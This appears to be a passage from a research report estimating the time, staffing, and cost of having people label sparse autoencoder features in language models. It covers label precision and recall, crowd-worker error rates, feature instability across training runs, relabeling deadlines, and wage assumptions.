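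A similar problem arises when many features respond to the same word in different settings. One of the larger dictionaries for the 2023 model has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the". The colored tokens would look nearly identical from page to page, so the labeler has to read the surrounding text to find out that a feature responds to "the" in mathematical writing, for example. The main 2023 dictionary also has three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A labeler in a hurry could give all three the same label, even though one fires only on single digits within base64 text.

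Abstract patterns take time to recognize because the texts may have no words in common. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one researcher considered a feature with the suggested label "missing" and at first found few texts that matched. On a closer look, the researcher noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words.

The slowest features may be those with no pattern at all, since a labeler can always look a little longer. Bricken and colleagues found that some features made sense only after deeper inspection, so a labeler who gives up early can miss a real pattern. Of the final diagnoses that the three researchers made by hand for Kim and colleagues, 18% to 24% were that the feature had no coherent pattern (arithmetic). The software was designed to give them many ambiguous features, so the share in a whole dictionary could be different. A project would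 need a time limit, after which the labeler records that they found no pattern and moves on.

### Times to use in planning

The figures below are the minutes one trained person spends labeling an average feature, after software has collected the texts and run any experiments on the model. They exclude training, breaks, and the time of any second person who checks the label.

| Depth | Low | Middle | High | Evidence |
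|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick label | 1 | 2 | 5 | Timed judgments of existing labels, from Kim and colleagues; writing time is assumed |
| Tested label | 5 | 10 | 30 | One timed study on images, from Chiaburu and colleagues; reading times are calculated |
| Functional label | 10 | 20 | 60 | No timed study; calculated from the amount of reading |

The low figure for a quick label applies when the feature is clear and the excerpts are short. Twenty excerpts of 17 tokens, the length Chen found on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small, come to about 255 words at three-quarters of a word per token. At 240 words a minute, reading them in full takes just over a minute, and an experienced labeler could skim. The middle figure includes hard features. If 80% of features take 1.25 minutes and the other 20% reach a five-minute limit, the average is two minutes. The high figure would apply if labelers had to read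 much longer texts. A Neuronpedia page for a feature of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B draws its examples from prompts of 128 tokens, and reading 20 of those in full would take eight minutes.

The middle figure for a tested label is ten minutes. This includes two minutes for the quick label, about five for reading 90 more short excerpts, and three for writing a few new texts and revising the label. Ninety is the number of images that Oikarinen and colleagues used per label. The total is slightly below the 12.5 minutes that Chiaburu and colleagues measured with beginners. The low figure assumes about 30 test excerpts and a label that needs little revision. The high figure allows for three rounds of ten minutes. A feature like the one for "errors in code" could easily require that much time, since each failed idea calls for new tests.

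The time estimate for the functional label is the least certain of the three. If the labeler compares the model's normal and altered outputs on 12 prompts, and each output is 100 words long, reading those 2,400 words adds ten minutes to the time for the tested label. Six prompts would add five minutes, which gives the low figure. The high figure is for features whose effect appears only on certain prompts or at certain strengths, because the labeler then has to design the experiments as well as read the results.

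## Checking labels and how many people each one needs

A label can sound right and still be too broad or too narrow. If it is too broad, some texts fit the label but don't activate the feature, which lowers the label's precision. If it is too narrow, the feature fires on texts that the label doesn't cover, which lowers its recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the label and activate the feature}}{\text{texts that fit the label}}$$

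$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the label and activate the feature}}{\text{texts that activate the feature}}$$

Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A hurried labeler might call it "stop". Suppose that word appears 1,000 times in a sample of text, including 50 times in one of the two phrases. The label "stop" covers all 50 activations, so its recall is 100%. But the feature fires on only 50 of the 1,000 occurrences, so the label's precision is 5%. If 30 of the 50 activations came from "don't stop", the label "the phrase 'don't stop'" would have 100% precision and 60% recall.

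Templeton and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of a concept, whereas here the label is a prediction of when the feature fires. So they call the label's recall "specificity" and its precision "sensitivity".

### How the errors show

The labeler can't tell that "stop" is too broad from the texts that activate the feature most strongly, because all of them contain the word. The labeler has to try other texts that contain it, such as "the bus stop", and see that the feature doesn't fire. If the label's precision is 5%, almost any of these texts will expose the problem. Smaller errors take more tests to find. If a label's precision is 80%, there is about an 11% chance that ten random texts that fit it will all activate the feature, and the labeler will miss the error. At a precision of 90%, the chance is 35%, and the labeler needs 22 texts to bring it below 10%.

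The labeler checks whether a label is too narrow by reading a random sample of the feature's activations, including weak ones. The result depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, the label "Arabic script" fits a much larger share of that feature's strong activations than of its weakest ones.

Measuring precision with a language model takes a lot of computation, because the model has to predict activations on a lot of text. Gao and colleagues therefore used a simpler program that writes labels as short word patterns. It takes a text that activates the feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which of its words don't matter. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was nearly always right when it predicted an activation but missed almost half of the actual activations. Another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall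 of 0.05.

Some features may not have a good label. Gao and colleagues write that a large fraction of the random activations they found, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept well enough. No short label will have both high precision and high recall for such a feature, however many people check it.

### Why a broad label can get a high score

The label "stop" in the example scored well on an automated measure that Bills and other OpenAI researchers proposed in 2023. A language model uses the label to predict the feature's activation at each token, and the score is high if the predictions match the real activations. Gao and colleagues explain that the score depends too much on recall.

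A test that compares activating excerpts with random ones can miss low precision. If "stop" makes up one in 10,000 tokens, 20 random excerpts of 32 tokens have only a 6% chance of containing it even once, so the test will usually miss the problem with the label. To catch it, someone has to search for excerpts that contain "stop" in other phrases and add them to the test.

Neuronpedia's founder reported a similar flaw after using OpenAI's score to grade labels that players wrote. If a feature's strongest activations are on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best label is "cat with a color before it". The label "the word 'cat'" often got a higher score, because the scoring tended to ignore the words around the token. A project that paid or ranked its labelers by such a score would encourage them to leave out the color.

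Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become rarer and more specific. When a label covers every activation of a feature, its precision is the frequency of the feature divided by the frequency of whatever the label describes. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for "stop", and a larger one splits it into 20 features for different phrases. The label "stop" still has full recall for each of the 20, but its average precision is now 5%. One of the 2023 dictionaries has about a hundred features for "the". If each activated on an equal share of the word's occurrences, the label "the" would have a precision of about 1% for each.

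### How closely automated scores follow human judgment

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, compared automated scores with human performance on 105 sparse autoencoder features from a small language model. In the human test, a person sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the one that doesn't, called the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves and averaged 64%, rising to 78% when the four excerpts came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

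A language model's results on the same test agreed fairly well with the people's results about which features were clear, although the people usually did better. This suggests that some features have a pattern that a person can see but a model does not detect.

Scores that use a written label varied more in how well they matched the human scores. In fuzzing, the test that Chen examined, a model judges whether marked tokens fit the label. In detection, the model judges whether an unmarked excerpt contains any token that activates the feature. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores, and detection scores 0.48. Fuzzing therefore accounts for about 59% of the variation in human scores between features, and detection for about 23% (the squares of the correlations).

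Even the correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence about the labels, because the people in the intruder test never saw them. They would have had little trouble with the "don't stop" feature, since an excerpt without the phrase would stand out. A model might also give the label "stop" a high fuzzing score, and the two results would then agree even though the label is too broad. The correlation does support using fuzzing to sort clear features from unclear ones, so that a project can assign more people to the unclear ones.

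There is little other human evidence on this. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that few studies have had people compare neurons directly with dictionary features.

### Mistakes that people share

The rating study in *Sparse Feature Circuits* found an error that a second rater may not catch. Raters saw the tokens that activated a feature most strongly, the output words whose probabilities changed most when researchers switched the feature off, and example texts with the activations shaded in blue. They rated interpretability on a 100-point scale, and random neurons averaged 32.6, compared with 52.8 for random features.

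The raters also judged the 30 features with the largest effects in each of two circuits. Features in the circuit that infers a person's profession from a biography averaged 81.5, and those in the circuit that matches verbs to their subjects averaged 62.3. The difference may come from what the features respond to. Many in the biography circuit respond to gendered pronouns and names, which a reader can spot quickly. The verb circuit has features for whether a noun is singular or plural and for where a relative clause begins.

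This would fit a pattern the researchers noticed in the written descriptions. Raters often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and ignored grammar, such as "plural nouns". The raters were machine-learning researchers from an online group for people interested in AI safety, so a lack of technical background doesn't explain the mistake. The researchers suggest trying different instructions. With little extra effort, a project could ask labelers to consider grammar and spelling before they write.

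Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns, but its strongest examples happen to come from political news. If one labeler writes "politics", a second who reads the same excerpts will probably agree. To find the mistake, someone has to test the feature on a recipe with plural nouns and a political sentence without any. One person who runs that test will learn more than three people who read the original excerpts.

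### Getting reliable answers from a noisy crowd

Crowd workers also make many ordinary mistakes. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk make them and developed two methods for getting reliable results despite them. This final version of their study of image models uses 180 images per label and three workers per image, up from 90 images and two workers in the first version.

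Earlier crowd studies showed workers the images that activated a neuron most strongly and asked how well a label fitted them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. Workers saw no images that activated the neuron weakly or not at all, so the studies could not detect cases where the concept was present but the neuron was inactive.

In their own test, workers mark which images contain the concept without seeing the neuron's activations, and software calculates the correlation between the workers' answers and the activations. The correlation is high only if the neuron is more active on images that fit the label than on images that don't, so a label scores lower if it is too broad or too narrow.

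The calculation should cover the whole collection of 50,000 images, which is too many to pay workers to mark. To choose a more informative sample than a random one, the researchers used SigLIP, an existing image-recognition model, to estimate how likely each image is to contain the concept. For each image, software multiplies two numbers: how far the neuron's activation is from its average, and how far SigLIP's estimate is from its average. It then favors images for which the product is large, whether positive or negative. The chance of selecting image *x* is

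$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{model}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

where *q*<sub>model</sub> is proportional to the size of the product and *p* is the equal chance that every image would have in a random sample. The second term makes sure that no image has a chance of zero. The software then corrects for the uneven selection by giving each image a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so an image with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much.

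Oikarinen and colleagues needed about a thirteenth as many images with this method as with random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. When SigLIP was almost always right, guided sampling reduced the average error in the estimated correlation from 68% to 9%. When SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was about 27% with either method.

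To measure the workers' error rate, the researchers used ten neurons for which they knew the correct answers, with 600 images per neuron and nine workers per image. Workers were wrong about 23% of the time, even though the study admitted only those with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. The first version of the study had put the error rate at 13%, based on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard".

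A 23% error rate makes workers' marks least reliable when the concept is rare. If 100 of 10,000 random images contain the concept, a worker who saw them all would correctly mark about 77 of those 100. The worker would also wrongly mark about 2,277 of the others, so only 3% of the marks would be right.

For this reason the researchers did not rely on a simple vote. They calculated the probability that the concept is present, given the answers and how likely it was beforehand. If *k* of *m* workers say yes, each worker errs at rate *e*, and the probability beforehand was π, then Bayes' rule gives

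$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-e)^k e^{m-k}}{\pi(1-e)^k e^{m-k} + (1-\pi)e^k(1-e)^{m-k}}$$

With an error rate of 23% and a starting probability of 5%, two yes answers out of three raise the probability that the concept is present to only 15%, though a majority vote would count it as present. Three yes answers out of three raise it to 66%. The starting probability can also come from SigLIP. If it is 50%, two yes answers out of three raise it to 77%.

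This reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods cut the cost of testing 1,000 labels about 40-fold, from about $90,000 to $2,160. The best labeling method in the study reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Some of the methods that used language models did worse because they relied on the strongest activations and produced labels that were too specific.

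With a small budget, it was better to rate more images with fewer workers per image. At about $2.20 per label, three workers per image was among the best choices. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label used without SigLIP, so a small human check can be less accurate than a machine check. People may still be worth including to catch mistakes that models share.

### What carries over to text features

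Both methods would work with text. A language model could look for excerpts likely to fit a label, and software could record the feature's activation on each. Guided sampling would probably matter even more than it did for images. For a feature that fires once in a million tokens, a random sample of 180 excerpts of 32 tokens each has only a 0.6% chance of including an activation.

The 23% error rate is less likely to carry over. Most people can tell quickly whether a photograph shows a lizard, but it takes longer to decide whether an excerpt is sarcastic or contains a relative clause. A project would have to measure its own error rate on features whose correct labels are already known. The formula also assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for features that respond to grammar.

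Another difference is that the workers judged labels but didn't write any. Software can count yes and no answers, but it can't find the majority answer among "DNA", "genetic code" and "strings of A, C, G and T". The simplest arrangement is for one person to write the label and others to check it. The checkers should mark which excerpts fit the label before they see the activations, as the Mechanical Turk workers did, so that the feature's behavior doesn't influence their answers. If they reject the label, someone has to write a new one, and the checking starts again.

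### How many people per feature

Suppose one person writes a label, others decide whether it is right, and the majority wins, with the writer counting as one vote in favor. If everyone errs independently at rate *e*, a group of three gets the wrong result when at least two of them err:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

At the Mechanical Turk error rate of 23%, the group's chance of a wrong result is 13%. About 9 of the 13 points come from wrong labels that the group accepts, and the other 4 come from good labels that it rejects. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups and under two other assumptions.

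| Error rate of each person | 1 person | 3 people | 5 people | 9 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, all independent | 23% | 13% | 8% | 3.5% |
| 23%, with a shared mistake on one label in ten | 23% | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| 10%, all independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

If everyone makes the same mistake on one label in ten, adding more voters can't bring the error rate below 10%. Voting can also make the result worse. If 70% of people would mistake a certain grammar feature for a topic feature, a majority vote among three people is wrong 78% of the time, and a majority vote among five is wrong 84% of the time.

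A project can save some labor by asking for a third vote only when the writer and the first checker disagree, because a third vote can't change the outcome when they agree. At an error rate of 10%, they disagree on 18% of labels, so a majority of three requires 2.2 people on average. At an error rate of 23%, they disagree on 35%, and the average is 2.4.

More careful labelers also reduce the number of people needed per label. When three members of Oikarinen's team rated images for the ten test neurons, their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.40 for the Mechanical Turk workers. On text features, Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.87 between two people's scores on the intruder test, across 40 features with only three to five questions each. These raters knew the research well, so hired labelers would probably agree less often.

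A reasonable range for redundancy is two to five people per feature, with three as the middle value.

| People per feature | When it is suitable | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Trained labelers with an error rate near 10% | One writes and one checks; a third decides if they disagree |
| 3 | Trained labelers whose error rate is uncertain | One writes and two check separately |
| 5 | Crowd workers with an error rate near 23% | One writes and four check separately |

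With only one person per feature, a project could still estimate the overall error rate by having someone check a random sample of the labels, but most of the wrong labels would stay in place. Beyond five people per feature, the gain depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Going from five to nine lowers the error rate from 8% to 3.5% if mistakes are independent, but only from 12% to 10% if people share a mistake on one label in ten. The extra time would be better spent on new test texts, which can expose a mistake even when everyone has made it.

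Checking a label usually takes less time than writing one. The researchers estimated that each Mechanical Turk worker spent one second per image, or about three minutes for 180 images, though text would take longer to read. Multiplying the full labeling time by the number of people assigned to each feature therefore gives an upper estimate of the labor, unless checkers have to write new labels for many features.

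## How often the labeling has to be repeated

A set of labels describes one dictionary for one model, so part of the labeling has to be repeated whenever researchers train a larger or better dictionary or the developer replaces the model. Some labels carry over to the new features, and people have to write the rest.

### Larger dictionaries split features

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which is known as feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The old label "San Francisco" is still true of all eleven but too broad for any of them. If the eleven divide the old feature's activations equally, the label's precision for each is about 9% at best. People would have to write eleven new labels, although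 they could start from the old one.

A larger dictionary can also make a label wrong for a feature that seems to have carried over from the smaller one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L. If the larger dictionary also has a feature for "lion", the general feature may stop firing on that word. Its strongest activations would look the same as before, so a labeler could easily miss the exception.

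Other features in a larger dictionary have no predecessor in the smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their two larger dictionaries, but none of the nearby features in the smallest one seemed related. Even if every label from the smallest dictionary fitted exactly one feature in the largest, about 91% of the largest dictionary's alive features would still need a label (arithmetic). Starting from the middle dictionary, 77% would.

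### Retraining at the same size

Labels can also go out of date when the dictionary stays the same size. Training begins from random numbers set by a starting value called the seed, and a different seed leads to a different dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose measured how much dictionaries differ between training runs. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then used software to match the features of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They did this once for the encoder's vectors and once for the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

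By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, much closer than random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, which are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

The features without a match were often interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its machine label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which texts activate it. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Even with nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

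Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a higher figure for GPT-2. Across 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Their dictionaries were half the size of the Pythia ones, and they compared only the decoder's vectors, so the test was easier to pass.

They also found that the result depends on how the autoencoder keeps its activations sparse. The table compares a penalty on total activation, which Anthropic used in 2024, with two other methods. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations, and JumpReLU learns a minimum activation for each feature.

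| Method | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activation | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The sparsity penalty gives the most repeatable features but the least accurate reconstruction. OpenAI used TopK for its GPT-4 dictionary, so its labels might be harder to carry over than labels for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which was trained with the penalty. No one appears to have compared dictionaries with millions of features this way, but Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as dictionaries grow, so even 30% could be too high an estimate at that size.

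Longer training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for their TopK dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappear leveled off at about 8%.

Those features matter less than the rest, so a project that lost only their labels would lose fairly little. Removing the features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. Many respond to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their machine labels, compared with 11% for the stable features.

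### Why a feature may have no single successor

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary trained with a new seed often divides the same region of the model's activity differently. They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and these reappeared in nearly every run. The other 20 all lay in one plane and reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe a plane equally well. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

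*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) translated *attribution graphs*, which map how features influence one another and the model's output, from one seed's features into another's and scored how much of each graph was recovered. Pairing the features one to one gave a score of 0.221. Describing each feature as a combination of up to 32 features from the other dictionary raised it to 0.568. That may be good enough for translating a graph, but an old label that applies in part to 32 new features gives little information about any one of them.

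### Retraining with more data

A project might save money by labeling a dictionary trained on little text, intending to improve the dictionary later. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide evidence against this. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. The study covered three language models and four kinds of autoencoder. These are the results for Google's Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a close relative of TopK:

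| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, activation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The dictionaries trained on 25 million tokens already reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference did. Someone who judged them by reconstruction alone would have started labeling too early and lost most of the labels after a longer training run.

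These shares may be higher than a project would get with a new seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. That would be an unlikely coincidence unless both runs started from the same random values.

The examples also show why a weak match isn't enough to reuse a label. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature was for medical words, such as those about cancer, and the other was for mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both machine labels described comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than".

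### Ways to carry labels over

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, estimated how often each remaining feature reappears, and kept the 16,384 most repeatable ones. After brief further training, the new dictionary rebuilt the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary one. A modest number of runs was enough, so the method mainly requires extra computing. But the further training made some features less repeatable, and the researchers did not measure how many labels would still apply.

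*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change that takes less compute, which is to tie each feature's encoder vector to its decoder vector during training. On a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, this made the features from different random seeds more similar throughout training.

Some claims of stability rest on flawed tests. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) criticizes a comparison involving the archetypal autoencoder, a proposed method that builds its features from typical examples in the data. Both runs in that comparison began with identical dictionaries, so their similarity at the end could not show that training had made them similar. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matches features between layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, may have a similar weakness. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the collection it used had the same seed.

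If the model has changed only slightly, researchers could reduce the relabeling by starting the new dictionary's training from the labeled one. Many features might then keep their index number and meaning, and people would check the ones that had moved furthest. Researchers would have to test this approach before relying on it.

Software should also compare when the features fire, because a label is a claim about a feature's activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that features' directions can look stable from run to run even when their activations are not stable.

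Labels are even harder to carry over to an entirely new model, because its internal numbers have no fixed relation to the old model's, so the directions of the features can't be compared. Software would have to run both models on the same texts and look for features that fire in the same places. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes a way to match features by activation that allows one feature to correspond to parts of several others. No published study appears to have measured how many human labels would still apply to a new model, so a cautious plan would assume that none would.

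### Two deadlines

How soon the labeling must start over depends on what the labels are for. If they should always describe the most capable model available, the work must be redone whenever a new model takes the lead. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability. In a 2026 analysis, it counted 17 models that ranked first between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks. Seven weeks is a little strict as a deadline, because Epoch AI counted any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

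Models stay in use long after better ones appear, so a year of service is a reasonable lenient deadline for labeling a model's features. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives retirement dates for many models that have a date in their names. The models from Claude 3 onward that Anthropic had retired by August 2026 lasted 12 to 25 months, counting from the date in their names. Anthropic promises to keep newer models available for at least about a year.

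Labelers would have only part of that period. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, about 17 months after the date in its name but only 14 months after Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for it. Labels finished in the last week before retirement would have been little use for monitoring the model in service, but they could still have helped researchers, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models.

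A project has to produce one set of labels a year under the lenient deadline and one every seven weeks, or between seven and eight a year, under the strict one.

### The relabeling load

Suppose the new dictionary has *N* alive features and old labels carry over to a share *m* of them. People have to label the other (1 − *m*)*N* from scratch. They also have to check the labels that software proposes to carry over. If software proposes one for a share *q* of the features, and a check takes a fraction *c* of the time needed for a new label, the total work is equivalent to writing

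$$L = (1-m)N + c\,q\,N$$

new labels.

A tested label takes about ten minutes, and checking an old label against a few new texts plausibly takes two, so *c* is 0.2. If software proposes only strong matches and all of them pass, *q* equals *m*. If *m* is the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B, people labeling a dictionary with 12 million alive features would write 8.4 million new labels and check 3.6 million old ones. The checks would take as long as writing 0.72 million new labels, so the total work would equal about 9.1 million new labels, 24% less than labeling every feature from scratch.

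| Assumption | Labels that carry over | Equivalent new labels |
|---|---|---|
| New model, nothing carries over | 0% | 12 million |
| New seed, as for Llama 3 8B | 30% | 9.1 million |
| New seed, as for Pythia 160M | 42% | 8.0 million |
| New seed, as for GPT-2 | 75% | 4.8 million |
| Pooled dictionary, best case | 95% | 2.9 million |

The 95% is an optimistic guess based on the cutoff Gerasimov and colleagues use for a stable feature. All the percentages above zero depend on the assumption that a label still fits when a feature has a geometric match, which none of these studies tested with people.

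Proposing more matches can waste time. In the BatchTopK dictionary that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 50 million tokens, the encoder and decoder gave the same partner for 83% of features, but only 29% passed the stricter test. If people checked all 83% and only the 29% passed, 12 million features would take as much work as writing 10.5 million labels, compared with 9.2 million if they checked only the strong matches. Checking a group of matches saves time only if the share that passes is larger than *c*, which is one in five here.

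A project could reduce the checking further by grouping the matches by similarity and having people check a sample of 400 from each group. If 95% of a sample passed, the true rate for the group would probably be within about two percentage points of that, and the project could accept the rest unchecked. For the Llama case, this would reduce the work to about 8.4 million labels but leave some wrong ones in place.

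## Person-hours, staff and cost for a whole dictionary

The total labor is the product of four numbers:

$$H = N \times t \times r \times D$$

*H* is the hours of labeling, *N* the number of alive features, *t* the hours one person spends on one label, *r* the number of people who work on each feature, and *D* the number of dictionaries. If some labels carry over from an older dictionary, the new one counts as less than 1 in *D*. It would count as 0.76 with the 30% overlap measured for Llama 3 8B.

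Staff and wages follow from the hours:

$$S = \frac{H}{h} \qquad C = H \times w$$

Here *h* is the hours each person works before the deadline, and *w* is the hourly wage.

The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million alive features. If one person spends one minute on each, the work takes 200,000 hours, or 100 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. About 714 people working 40 hours a week could finish in seven weeks, the typical time before a new model takes the lead. At $15 an hour, their wages would come to $3 million.

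One minute is the low figure for a quick label, and it leaves no time to check the result. If three people each spend five minutes on a feature, the total work and cost grow by a factor of 15, to 3 million hours and $45 million. Five minutes is the low figure for a tested label, and the middle figure of ten minutes doubles both.

### Hours and staff for each case

The table leaves out training, management and rejected work. The cases with three people use the middle value for redundancy, and the last column assumes full-time staff.

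| Case | Minutes × people | Hours | Person-years | Wages at $15 an hour | Staff for seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million features, quick, unchecked | 1 × 1 | 200,000 | 100 | $3 million | 714 |
| 12 million, quick | 2 × 3 | 1.2 million | 600 | $18 million | 4,300 |
| 12 million, tested, low time | 5 × 3 | 3 million | 1,500 | $45 million | 10,700 |
| 12 million, tested | 10 × 3 | 6 million | 3,000 | $90 million | 21,400 |
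| 15 million, tested | 10 × 3 | 7.5 million | 3,750 | $113 million | 26,800 |
| 12 million, functional | 20 × 3 | 12 million | 6,000 | $180 million | 42,900 |
| 12 million at each of 60 layers, tested | 10 × 3 | 360 million | 180,000 | $5.4 billion | 1.3 million |
| 1 billion, quick, unchecked | 1 × 1 | 16.7 million | 8,300 | $250 million | 59,500 |
| 1 billion, tested, low time | 5 × 3 | 250 million | 125,000 | $3.75 billion | 893,000 |
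| 1 billion, tested | 10 × 3 | 500 million | 250,000 | $7.5 billion | 1.8 million |
| 1 billion, functional | 20 × 3 | 1 billion | 500,000 | $15 billion | 3.6 million |

The ranges around the middle cases are wide. Tested labels for 12 million features would take 2 million person-hours if two people each spent five minutes on every feature, or 30 million if five people each spent 30 minutes. For functional labels, the same calculation gives 4 million to 60 million person-hours.

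*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the one-minute case is possible, at least for image models. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, with maps of where it fires. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new image or wrote a short description of it. They gave 13,400 usable responses in sessions of 10 to 13 minutes, which works out to about 20 seconds per response. Roughly a third of the trials asked for a description. Participants were most confident about the features of a model that came last or second to last on every measure of how well they understood it, so a project that accepts fast, confident labels without checking them would probably keep many bad ones.

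The estimates for the tested cases may be too high, because they count a full ten minutes for each checker. Oikarinen and colleagues' crowd check cost $0.72 per label. At $15 an hour, ten minutes of a writer's time costs $2.50, so writing and checking together would cost $3.22 per feature, or about $39 million for 12 million features instead of $90 million. However, text would cost more to check than their images did, and the $0.72 doesn't cover rewriting labels that fail.

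The 60-layer case assumes a dictionary as large as Claude 3 Sonnet's at every layer. Labeling the whole model would take much less work with smaller dictionaries. With one dictionary of 256,000 features per layer, the largest Gemma 3 model has at most 16 million features. Writing and testing labels for all of them would take about 8 million hours, not much more than for a single large dictionary.

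Some layers are also harder to label than others. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of three image models, found that features were generally easier to interpret in early and late layers than in middle layers. Some middle-layer features represented things like the narrow space between two objects, which took considerable effort to recognize. If language models follow the same pattern, labeling times measured at the middle layer would overestimate the time needed for most other layers. The researchers labeled 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer, and cross-checked them. Labeling 12 million this way would take about 1,800 times as much work.

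### What an hour of labeling costs

The $15 wage is the median for all 160 US data workers surveyed in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and its partner TechEquity. Full-time employees in the survey had a median of $21, which is also the average given in *Data Annotator Salary in the United States* (2026), a page on a salary-comparison website. A worker described in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* started at $15, and Colin and colleagues paid their participants about $16.

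Hiring worldwide would cost less. TELUS Digital advertises freelance annotation work at $6 to $18 an hour, depending partly on where the annotator lives. Pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk is lower still, with an estimated median of $1.77 an hour, according to a letter from legislators criticizing such conditions, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review. A planner shouldn't budget for that wage. It would be unfair to workers, and lower pay is unlikely to reduce the frequent mistakes that Oikarinen and colleagues found among workers there.

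People with specialized knowledge cost more. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) puts the average for AI trainers at $31 an hour, ranging from $12 to over $200. Mercor recruits these workers, so it has a reason to make the pay look attractive. The researchers in the study by Kim and colleagues earned $70.

For the 6 million hours of the middle tested case, these wages give:

- $36 million at $6 an hour
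- $90 million at $15
- $126 million at $21
- $186 million at $31
- $420 million at $70

Functional labels need the more expensive workers, because the labeler has to understand what an experiment on the model shows. At $31 an hour, the 12 million hours would cost $372 million, about twice the figure in the table.

Experts might need fewer checks, which would reduce the hours and cost. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers independently rated whether machine-written functional labels were plausible, and they agreed on 37 of 40 features. If one expert wrote each label, a second checked it, and a third reviewed the 7.5% on which they disagreed, the work would fall to 8.3 million hours and $257 million. But forty features is a small sample, and two experts can both find a wrong label plausible.

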